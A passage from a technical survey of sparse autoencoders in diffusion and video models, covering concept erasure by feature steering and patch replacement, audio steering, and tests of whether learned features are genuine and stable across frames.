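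These scores count an image as a successful removal whenever the classifier fails to recognise the concept, so a grey smear counts as much as an image in which the dog has been cleanly removed. This weakness affects everything built on the scores.

### One feature for each concept

Tuning takes many trials when a concept is spread over several features. With seven possible strengths and up to 30 features, each object requires 210 trials. *SAEMNESIA* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to seven by training the dictionary to represent each concept with a single feature.

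They start from an ordinary dictionary, assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature and continue training with labelled activations. An extra loss term rewards the assigned feature j for responding when its concept is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_j)$$

The value v is the feature's score before the TopK rule, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The term is 0.69 for a score of 0 and only 0.02 for a score of 4. It applies only to images with the concept, so it doesn't stop a dog feature from responding to cats. An L1 penalty indirectly discourages such responses, and another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features.

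Training concentrated the concepts as intended. For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. At most denoising steps, a simple classifier using only the top feature did nearly as well across the 20 objects as one using the whole dictionary.

On object removal, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5% over the three measures. Cassano and colleagues report this as a 9.2-point gain over SAeUron, based on their own run of SAeUron's published dictionaries, which averaged 82.3%. SAeUron's original figures, in the table above, average 90.0%, which would make the gain only 1.5 points. The new run removed objects more often (87.2%) but kept styles less often (74.1%) than the original, as one would expect from stronger edits. SalUn averaged 94.3%, higher than both methods.

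### Editing the text instead

Other methods act before the denoising network. Concept Steerers (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find a concept's directions in the text encoder's output. Cassano and colleagues argue that editing only the text representation can fail against adversarial prompts that exploit deeper layers.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) also edit prompt embeddings, in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They write the list of concepts by hand and give each one a block of ten numbers. A prompt's sparse code contains the blocks of the concepts it mentions and zeros everywhere else. They jointly train the blocks and a decoder so that the decoded codes match the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU. Every prompt that mentions blond hair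 has the same ten numbers for it in its code, so the edit from blond to brown hair consists of replacing that block with the one for brown hair.

The group tested combinations missing from the training prompts, such as a character with blond hair and blue eyes on a boat. The hair colour changed correctly in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total. They call the results preliminary, note that hair colour may be an easy case and report that edits sometimes altered other parts of the picture. Since they trained no encoder, the system can't detect a concept in an unfamiliar prompt. It also can't find concepts that nobody put on the list, and finding such concepts is one of the main reasons for training a dictionary without labels.

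Editing the prompt embedding avoids directly changing the activations inside the image generator. But it is less precise, because a prompt embedding has no patches, so the network determines where the changed concept appears.

### What strong edits do to the activations

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) argues that features detect objects well but are poor for controlling what a model generates. Three of the paper's authors had earlier worked on SAEmnesia, which is one of the methods it tests. The others are SAeUron, Surkov and colleagues' dictionary for SDXL Turbo, and G-SAE, a supervised design that the paper adapts from language models.

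All four use features to mark where an object is. A patch counts as part of the object if any of the concept's features exceeds its average activation. The marked patches are scattered at early denoising steps and become concentrated on the object as the image forms.

The methods differ in how they then suppress the object. For G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, the researchers subtract the concept's decoder direction from the original activation:

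$$\tilde{x} = x - s\,m\,f^{\text{dec}}$$

The mask m is 1 at a marked patch and 0 elsewhere, and s is the strength. SAeUron and SAEmnesia instead change the activation values by the multiplication rule above and decode the altered list:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The subtraction shifts every marked patch by the same amount, while the multiplication shifts a patch further the more active the feature is. The multiplication also gives the decoder negative activation values, which the dictionary never produces by itself. As written here, the second formula omits the reconstruction error that SAeUron reports restoring, so an implementation that follows the formula literally would add another source of distortion.

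To see whether the edits push activations outside the network's normal range, the group generated an image of each object and recorded the activations at the marked patches, with and without the edit. At each method's median strength, many values fell outside the original distribution. The lengths of the activation vectors changed even more, from around 100 without the edit to nearly 1,000 in some cases. In the earlier example, if the decoder direction has length one, moving a feature from 3 to −60 shifts the activation by 63, more than half the length of a typical unedited vector.

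| Method | Values outside the normal range | Vector lengths outside the normal range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo dictionary | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

For the last column, a vision-language model flagged images that were nearly uniform or contained ghostly silhouettes or blobs that broke the surrounding style. It flagged only 1% to 2% of unedited images. If anything, it undercounted artefacts in edited images. On a sample of 150 images, a majority of the 18 human annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, compared with the 39.5% the model had reported.

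The table doesn't prove that unusual activations cause the artefacts. SDXL Turbo has by far the most values out of range but only slightly more damaged images than SAeUron. The next experiment is better evidence, because it keeps the detection step and changes only the edit.

### Replacing patches instead of changing them

Cassano and colleagues use the features only to mark the patches that contain the object, then replace each marked patch's activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch of the same image. The next block therefore receives only activations that the network itself just produced, and there is no intervention strength to tune. They also replace the activations of patches immediately around the marked area. The SAeUron version removed the object in 85% of images with this margin but only 49% without it, so information about an object evidently spreads beyond the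 patches where its features are active.

Copying a randomly chosen unmarked patch worked better than copying the nearest one, probably because the nearest patch still carries some information about the object. In one comparison, random choice removed 77.8% of objects, while copying the nearest patch removed 59.5%.

| Dictionary and edit | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Images with artefacts |
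|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 93.5% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE, steering | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE, replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 22.5% |
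| SDXL Turbo, steering | 13.9% | 85.6% | not measured | 49.7% | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | not measured | 50.2% | 8.0% |

The best result, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, the best earlier method that uses dictionary features, and about one point above SalUn. The 3.82-point gain reflects changes to both the dictionary and the edit. With the same dictionary, replacement adds about two points for SAeUron and SAEmnesia and more than five for G-SAE. The drop in artefacts is much larger and occurs with all four dictionaries. In a separate comparison with SAEmnesia's steering, people preferred the replacement image in 75% of judgements, preferred the steered one in 4%, and called both bad in another 20%.

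Neither edit works in SDXL Turbo. The object remains recognisable in about 86% of images, even though steering damages 61% of them. This may be because the researchers edited up.0.1, which Surkov and colleagues had linked to colour and texture. Replacement has a low artefact rate in this model, but mostly on images that still contain the object.

In a test of nudity removal, damage to the images can make a method look more effective than it is. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 exposed body parts over 4,703 images. SAEmnesia's steering reduced this to 47, but 98% of its images had artefacts. Replacement left 27 exposed parts and artefacts in 39.7% of images. For SAeUron, however, steering left slightly fewer exposed parts than replacement, 18 against 21.

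Replacement depends entirely on the mask. With SAeUron's dictionary, it reduced artefacts from 98% to 4% in images of birds, but only from 57% to 53% in images of dogs, and it left them at 31% in images of humans. The researchers attribute similar differences between objects in SAEmnesia to how well its features detect each object. Replacement can also arrange natural parts unnaturally, such as by putting a patch of sky in the middle of a lawn. The researchers checked that replacement vectors resemble the image's other vectors, but this check can't detect misplaced parts.

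### Would gentler or better-chosen edits help?

Weaker edits do less damage, but in the published examples they often leave the object in place. The strengths in these tests come from searches guided by removal scores, which don't penalise settings that ruin the image. A search that also scored image quality would probably choose weaker edits, which would remove the object less often. Cassano and colleagues made a similar compromise for the example pictures in the SAEmnesia paper, using a strength of −1 and editing only the last 25 denoising steps to reduce artefacts.

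The strongest evidence for gentle edits comes from styles. SAeUron removed 95.8% of them at a strength of −1. *Look But Don't Touch* tested objects and nudity but not styles, so its findings apply to the strengths that object removal seems to need and provide little evidence about lighter changes. Adding a feature also worked at moderate strength in the experiments on SDXL Turbo and FLUX.

Limiting the edit to the object's own patches isn't enough to prevent artefacts. The G-SAE and SDXL Turbo edits both had this restriction, and 43% and 61% of their images, respectively, had artefacts.

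Supervision helps detection more than control. Steering with the two supervised dictionaries produced somewhat fewer artefacts than steering with SAeUron, but still damaged almost half of the images. Supervision provided the best mask, since G-SAE with patch replacement had the highest average of all.

DifFRACT's colour experiments suggest that choosing features from a circuit may also reduce the damage, but a strong push can still move the network's activations outside their normal range.

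### A test in music

Music diffusion models can also be used to test steering, since they resemble video models in how they handle time. Each token covers a short slice of the recording, and denoising revises all the tokens together. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska et al., 2026) compared sparse features with plain steering vectors in ACE-Step, a transformer that generates music from text.

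They first looked for the layers that control musical concepts. They generated a piece from one prompt while giving a single cross-attention layer a different prompt, for example one with "female vocal" changed to "male vocal". A layer's impact is the fraction of the full effect achieved by changing the prompt in that layer alone. If changing the prompt everywhere raises a similarity score from 0.2 to 0.3 and changing it in one layer raises it to 0.25, that layer's impact is 0.5. Of ACE-Step's 24 cross-attention layers, layer 8 had an average impact of 0.49 and layer 7 had 0.29, while the next highest was 0.09. Impact was similarly concentrated in a U-Net and another transformer. A transformer can therefore have a few layers that control most concepts, even without the bottleneck that guides the choice of block in a U-Net.

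The group made a plain steering vector, which needs no dictionary, by taking the difference between a layer's average activations on pieces with a concept and on pieces without it. For the sparse version, they trained dictionaries on layers 7 and 8, picked the features that respond to the concept but rarely otherwise, and summed their decoder directions. In both cases, they then added a multiple of the vector to the layer's output.

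They tested nine concepts at 30 strengths, with 100 pieces at each strength. The main score rises when an edit brings out more of the concept for the same amount of change to the rest of the music. It has two versions, one using the model MuQ and the other using CLAP to measure how well the music fitted the concept. For each method, the strongest edit could change the music only about as much as a new prompt would.

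| Method | Layers edited | Score with MuQ | Score with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders (small weight changes) | all | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Plain steering vector | all | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Plain steering vector | 7 and 8 | 0.104 | 0.065 |
| Sparse features | 7 and 8 | 0.118 | 0.070 |

Sparse features scored highest, but their lead over plain vectors in the same layers is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.019 on each MuQ score. Restricting the plain vector to the right layers improved its score by 0.029, twice the gain from switching to sparse features. When 32 listeners rated how seamlessly an edit introduced the concept, plain vectors scored 3.32 out of 5 and sparse features 3.22. When the researchers changed two or three concepts at once, sparse features scored best in five of nine combinations and plain vectors in three.

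The group also chose the number of features separately for each concept and layer. For mood, the best setting used 500 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 8. A control made of 510 features is hardly easier to understand than a plain vector, so it loses the readability that a dictionary is meant to provide.

Even at full strength, steering with sparse features changed the sound's production-quality score by only 0.03 from its starting value of 7.40 on a 10-point scale. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that a normalisation layer after the edited block brings the activations back towards their usual scale, and that the cap on strength prevents extreme edits. This shows that steering with features needn't damage the output. The finding is compatible with the results on object removal, because the quality test covered only edits that add a concept, and none of the benchmark's edits had to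 remove one completely.

Steering that varies over time remains largely untested. The experiments used the same steering vector for every slice of a recording, so they show that steering can make a whole piece more piano-like, but not that it can bring in a piano halfway through. Most of the interesting edits to a video would need control over when a change happens.

The study also found that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect can be the wrong one to steer. Another steering method, AUSteer, selects the activation coordinates that most consistently separate pieces with a concept from pieces without it. For piano, 59% of the coordinates it selected were in layer 22 and only 2.4% were in layers 7 and 8. Restricting it to layers 7 and 8 raised its score from 0.049 to 0.102.

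### Detection without clean editing

Features that detect an object are useful even if nobody can safely turn them up or down. They can flag an unwanted object during generation and mark the patches that contain it, so that another method can edit those patches, as in patch replacement. This may not require a dictionary, because the features in these experiments were found using labelled examples, and a simple linear classifier trained on the same labels could also mark patches. Cassano and colleagues compared four dictionaries with each other but not with such a classifier.

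Detection is also a weak defence against deliberate attacks. The group searched for short strings of text that bring back an erased object when added to the start of a prompt. Under this attack, patch replacement kept the object out of only 28% of images with SAeUron's dictionary and 56% with SAEmnesia's. Steering did slightly better, at 34% and 58%.

Strong edits provide weak causal evidence about what a feature represents. If a strong edit to a supposed speed feature makes a falling ball move strangely, the feature might represent speed, or the edit might have disrupted the network. Smaller edits reduce this ambiguity. Copying in activations from another clip where the ball falls faster also helps, because the network produces those values in normal use. Unlike patches replaced in a single image, the copied activations would have to fit the neighbouring frames as well as the rest of the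 picture.

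## How can one tell whether a feature is real?

A feature can look convincing and still have the wrong label, play no part in what the network does, or fail to appear when the dictionary is retrained. Researchers usually present a feature by showing the images that activate it most strongly, which can't rule out any of these problems. Stronger tests exist, but the most demanding ones were done on language models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of them on diffusion models.

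### What a gallery leaves out

A gallery shows only the patches that activate a feature most strongly. In *D-Scope*, each gallery contains 64 patches taken from 10,000 generated images. A feature whose strongest patches all show red cars might also respond, more weakly, to anything red, and its gallery would look the same. In a large dictionary, some features may also have coherent galleries by chance. If just 1% of 18,432 features did, that would be 184 galleries, far more than a paper can print.

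*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) includes a small comparison, judged by eye, of image galleries from trained dictionaries and from dictionaries with random weights. The comparison used CLIP's image encoder and images at four levels of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer concept, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the trained dictionaries did not always differ sharply from the random ones.

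In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information a network contains from information it uses. They also distinguish evidence that a component affects the output from evidence of what the component does.

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Published for diffusion models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict activations on new images from the label | A label that fits only the gallery | Whether the network uses the feature | Yes, for image generators |
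| Change the feature during generation | A direction with no influence on the output | What the feature does in normal use | Yes, for image generators |
| Train the dictionary again from a different random start | A feature peculiar to one run | Whether the feature has a clear meaning | Apparently not |
| Train a dictionary with some parts fixed at random values | A good score that requires little learning | Which individual features are meaningful | Apparently not |
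| Train a dictionary on an untrained network | Structure that comes only from the data and the architecture | What the trained network does with the feature | Apparently not |

### Good reconstruction with few features in use

Many features are active too rarely to fill a gallery. *D-Scope* trained 150 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two 0.6-billion-parameter diffusion transformers that generate an image in one denoising step. The dictionaries covered five layers of each model, three dictionary families (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) and five input settings. Three settings used unscaled activations and differed only in the dictionary's starting offset, which was zero, the average activation or the geometric median, which extreme values affect less than the average. The other two rescaled the activations, either separately for each token or all by one factor.

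Besides explained variance, the group measured the share of features that were active during the last 256,000 training tokens. They also sampled 184 features from each dictionary and checked how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. Here are four of the TopK dictionaries for Nitro-1-PixArt:

| Layer and starting offset | Explained variance | Features in use | Sampled features active in 64 images |
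|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, zero | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Layer 2, average activation | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Layer 26, zero | 94.28% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Layer 26, average activation | 94.50% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

In the first row, 0.5% is one feature out of 184. The pattern held in all 30 matched pairs, with the dictionary for layer 26 explaining less variance than the one for layer 2 but using more of its features.

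An average quality score can hide the same problem. The group measured how similar the patches in each gallery were, counting only features with enough images. When the offset started at the average activation, the median similarity was 0.234 for JumpReLU dictionaries and 0.225 for TopK dictionaries, but these medians covered only 6% of the JumpReLU features, compared with 75% of the TopK features.

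### Predicting activations on new images

A correct label should help predict where a feature will be active in new images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using dictionaries for three image encoders, not generators. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a vision-language model caption every square. A language model then read the captions and activations for five of a feature's ten strongest images and guessed the concept. Using only captions, it predicted the activation in every square of the other five images and of five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

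Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of dictionary, encoder and dataset. As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions for one dictionary, and its score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. They also asked 16 people to do the same task, and the language model's scores on individual images correlated with theirs at 0.62. But this comparison covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

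Every dictionary reconstructed activations well, with an explained variance of at least 0.89, so good reconstruction is again weak evidence of interpretability. Measures of interpretability also ranked the dictionaries differently. The dictionary with the best monosemanticity score, 0.106, had a prediction score of only 0.16, while the one with the best prediction score had a monosemanticity score of 0.001. The monosemanticity score is based on how similar a feature's activating images are, which can bias it on video because frames from one clip look alike whatever the feature represents.

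The low prediction scores may come from the captioner or the language model rather than the features, because captions lose visual detail. The scores may also be low because many of the dictionaries were barely sparse. About half of the features were active at once in the L1 dictionaries and a fifth in the TopK ones, compared with 0.3% in *D-Scope*'s TopK dictionaries. A third design, which used 0.8% of its features at a time, had the best prediction score for six of the nine pairs of encoder and dataset.

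Surkov et al. and Shabalin et al. ran simpler label tests on image generators, and *D-Scope* adds a test of detection. It uses labelled images to choose one SANA-Sprint feature that responds to nudity, then tests that feature on 118 images of other scenes. In 98% of pairs of one image with nudity and one without, the feature is more active on the image with nudity. This is strong evidence for that feature, but *D-Scope* chose it from thousands, so the result doesn't show how reliable a typical feature is.

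### Steering with a feature chosen by text

Accurate prediction doesn't show that the network uses a feature, so researchers also change the feature and measure the effect. But Hu and colleagues point out that the rest of the network can partly compensate for the change, so a small effect doesn't prove that the feature is unimportant.

*D-Scope* uses the galleries to choose which feature to change. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, turns each of a feature's 64 patches P into a vector E(P) of length one. The feature's visual centroid is the average of these vectors, weighted by activation a and rescaled to length one, which is what ν does:

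$$v_i = \nu\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,E(P_{ij})\Bigr)$$

A user describes the desired change in words, and direct retrieval selects the feature whose centroid is closest to the text's vector. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the vector for a reference text. Suppose the space has two coordinates, one for dresses and one for redness, and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature with centroid (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a red feature with centroid (0, 1) scores 0.6, so direct retrieval selects the dress feature, which doesn't help recolour a dress. Subtracting the vector for "dress", (1, 0), leaves (−0.2, 0.6), so contrastive retrieval selects the red feature.

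The method then adds the chosen feature's decoder direction to the activations in layer 14 at every denoising step, only at the patches that contain the object. The benchmark has 100 target concepts, such as a metal chair or an open umbrella, each in ten contexts. In half of the 1,000 cases, the original prompt does not specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a different one, such as a wooden chair instead of a metal one. An edit's gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the target text.

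For comparison, the researchers generated a target image from a prompt that describes the finished edit. They subtracted the object's average activation in the original image from its average in the target image and steered with the difference. Unlike feature retrieval, this reference method uses the target activations. The table gives each method's gain as a share of the reference gain. It includes SANA, SANA-Sprint's multi-step teacher, for which the researchers reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries.

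| Generator | Direct retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | Contrastive retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | Contrastive retrieval, best dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 56% | 79% | 86% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 62% | 69% | 78% |
| SANA | 57% | 82% | 86% |

By this measure, a single direction achieves most of what the reference method does. Colours and textures were easier to change than an object's state or shape. Contrastive retrieval raised the gain for every dictionary on all three generators, but on SANA it also changed the rest of the image more.

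The 86% figure depends on a generous procedure. For both the features and the reference method, the researchers tried ten strengths per case and kept the one with the highest gain. They used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, select the strength and score the result, so an edit that happens to suit SigLIP 2 is favored at all three steps. The benchmark also doesn't compare the features with random directions. With ten attempts per case, even a random direction would probably show some gain. If it reached 40% of the reference gain, for example, a feature at 86% would cover only 77% of the distance between the random direction and the reference.

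A second experiment in *D-Scope* has a better control. The researchers suppressed ten artistic styles with one feature each, then tried a feature for a different style as a control. In the best configurations, the matching feature removed the style from 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's images and 44.0% of Nitro's, while the wrong feature removed it from 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect depends on which feature is changed. The researchers had to train new style classifiers because the one released with UnlearnCanvas recognised under 10% of the styles in images from these two generators, so almost every image would have counted as a successful removal.

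Interpretability can also be a weak predictor of control when whole dictionaries are compared. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 dictionaries on three language models and found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between how well a language model could explain their features and how well the features steered. This means that the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steers better about 65% of the time. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, steering improved but the correlation disappeared. They chose the steering strength on one set of instructions and measured the result on another, which would also be a useful precaution for image benchmarks.

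### Training the dictionary again

Dictionary training starts from random weights, and a feature that reflects the network should appear whatever the start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same activations from GPT-2, in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then estimated how often each feature of one dictionary reappears in the N = 95 others:

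$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(f_i,\, f_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

Here f is a decoder direction, and the bracket is 1 if dictionary k has a direction within about 46 degrees of f_i. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

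More training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%, where it levelled off. An L1 dictionary with similar sparsity had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%, so stability alone is a poor reason to prefer a design.

Unstable features aren't necessarily noise. Together, the unstable features from one run cover much the same region of activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differ. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees reconstruct them exactly as well as three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, but the nearest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart and don't count as a match. The choice of directions is arbitrary even though the plane they lie in is real. The direction in which something moves through a video also varies around a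 circle, so dictionaries for video generators could well divide it into different features in each run.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that dictionaries can function alike without having the same features. Repeated runs use the same training loss, so they can't show whether a different loss would have produced other features. *D-Scope* trained each of its 150 dictionaries only once, so it is unknown how many of their features would reappear in another run.

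### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of a dictionary's score depends on learning. They trained dictionaries on two language models while holding part of each one at its random starting values. One baseline has a frozen decoder and another a frozen encoder. In a third, each decoder direction may move, but only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B:

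| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. The editing test measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. In an automatic test of feature labels, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the one with the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

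The baselines are only partly random, though. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and label tests depend only on that. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to matter when 160 features are used together. Across two models and several layers, full training was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on concept detection. A high score is best read as weak evidence until one knows the baseline score, which *D-Scope* doesn't report for steering.

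The same paper has a test on artificial data, where the true features are known. Four kinds of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variance when some features were much rarer than others. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. If this holds for video generators, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still miss most rare events.

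An untrained network provides a different control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared from one run to the next, but automatic label scores could still be high, so those scores alone would not have revealed this instability. An untrained diffusion transformer can't generate images, but researchers could run it on noised photographs, as Huang and colleagues did with a trained one. Its tokens would still contain colours and edges from the photographs, so a dictionary would probably find some colour features. Any feature that appears equally clearly in the untrained network can't count as something the model learned.

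## What happens to features across the frames of a video?

The features that an ordinary sparse autoencoder assigns to an object can differ from one frame to the next, even when the picture barely changes. Adding terms to the training loss makes the features steadier, but may do so partly by leaving out information about motion. The main evidence comes from encoders, networks that analyse images or video, rather than from video generators. Several of the methods began in work on language models.

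### Why features flicker

Suppose a hand moves slowly across a clip, and one patch shows part of it in two neighbouring frames. A TopK dictionary that keeps the two highest-scoring features per token scores the patch 5.0 on "hand", 3.1 on "skin" and 3.0 on "finger" in the first frame. In the second frame the light shifts slightly, the scores become 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1, and TopK keeps "finger" instead of "skin". The activation barely changed, but "finger" rose from zero to 3.1 and "skin" fell from 3.1 to zero, even though the patch still shows skin.

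Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that some switching of this kind is unavoidable when the limit on active features is too tight. If the activations near a point vary in m independent directions and the dictionary can use at most m features for each point, a dictionary with low error has to use different sets of features for some neighbouring points. They also note that the usual training loss adds up a separate term for each token. This amounts to assuming that the concepts present at one moment are independent of those present at the next. The assumption fits video badly because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical.

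### How much steadiness a dictionary loses

In April 2026, two researchers published the first systematic study of sparse autoencoders on video representations. The encoders were DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately, and VideoMAE, which learned from video by filling in hidden patches. The clips came from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), where people do simple things with objects in front of a mostly still camera, and from Kinetics-400, where the camera moves more. The TopK dictionaries had 6,144 features for 768-dimensional activations, with 64 features active at a time.

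The study measures steadiness by the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. On 10,000 SSv2 clips, DINOv2's coordinates averaged 0.435 and the dictionary's features averaged 0.277, which is 36% lower. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because a feature for a hand should switch off when the hand leaves the patch, and the correlation doesn't distinguish this from flicker.

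The researchers first tried to repair the features after training. They either averaged each feature with its own past, at two strengths, or chose the top features from those active in either of two neighbouring frames. The accuracy of a linear classifier that identified actions from the features then fell from 19.1% to between 7.1% and 8.2%. The repairs also didn't reliably make the features steadier, with correlations of 0.280, 0.210 and 0.150. Averaging over time should raise this correlation, so the measure may not work as expected on smoothed features.

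### The precedent in language models

The alternative is to reward steadiness during training. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) did this for two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reasoned that the topic of a passage persists from word to word while grammar changes quickly, so they reserved 20% of the dictionary for slow, high-level features and left the rest free to represent details.

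The two groups are nested, a design called Matryoshka after the Russian dolls. The loss contains one reconstruction from the high-level features alone and another from the whole dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nested}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{all}} \rVert_2^2$$

The high-level features thus have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and the others fill in what is missing. A contrastive loss then acts on the high-level features only. For a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, its main part is:

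$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

Here z contains the high-level activation values and s is cosine similarity. The loss is low when a token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors from other pairs. With two pairs and similarities of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other, a token's loss is 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69. Features that are equally active in every text therefore don't lower the loss by staying steady, as they would under a simple penalty on change. When Bhalla and colleagues used such a penalty instead on Pythia, accuracy in identifying a token's topic fell by 7 points and accuracy in identifying its passage fell by 10.

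On Gemma, the contrastive dictionary explained 75% of the variance, as much as a nested dictionary without the contrast. Its high-level features changed less abruptly than the nested dictionary's (0.10 versus 0.15 on a measure where lower means steadier), but its low-level features changed more abruptly (0.15 versus 0.12).

In some versions, steadier features also captured fast-changing content less well. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with one from further back in the text, accuracy at identifying the passage rose by 11 points, but accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10. Grammar changes quickly from token to token, as motion often does from frame to frame in video.

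Reserving a group of features for slow content doesn't guarantee that the group will capture it. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) retrained the design and found the expected order on Gemma but the reverse on Pythia. On Pythia, the high-level group scored 0.18 and the low-level group 0.11, compared with 0.09 and 0.17 in the original work.

### Three contrastive losses for video

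The April study adds a similar loss to the reconstruction error, with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}, \qquad \ell(z, z^{+}) = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(s(z, z')/\tau)}$$

The contrastive part averages ℓ over pairs of tokens. In each pair, z⁺ is the token that z should resemble, and the sum runs over z⁺ and a set of other tokens for contrast. A lower temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count for more. In a video, a token has neighbours in space as well as in time, so there are several ways to choose the pairs. If z with subscripts f and p is the code for patch p in frame f, the three versions are, in outline:

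$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} = \ell(z_{f,p},\, z_{f+1,p})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \ell(z_{f,p},\, z_{f+1,p}) + \ell(z_{f,p},\, z_{f,q})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raster}} = \ell(z_i,\, z_j) \quad \text{for all adjacent tokens } i, j$$

The temporal loss pairs each patch with the same patch in the next frame. The separate loss adds an independent term for another patch in the same frame. The raster loss, named after the row-by-row scan of a television picture, uses one term for all adjacent pairs, within a frame and between frames. The researchers also combined the temporal and separate losses with a nested dictionary split 20:80, as in the language work.

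They tried 29 settings on DINOv2 and SSv2. The table shows the ones they selected as a reasonable balance, and in the last row the one they selected for steadiness:

| Dictionary | Explained variance (R²) | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DINOv2 activations) | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary TopK | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
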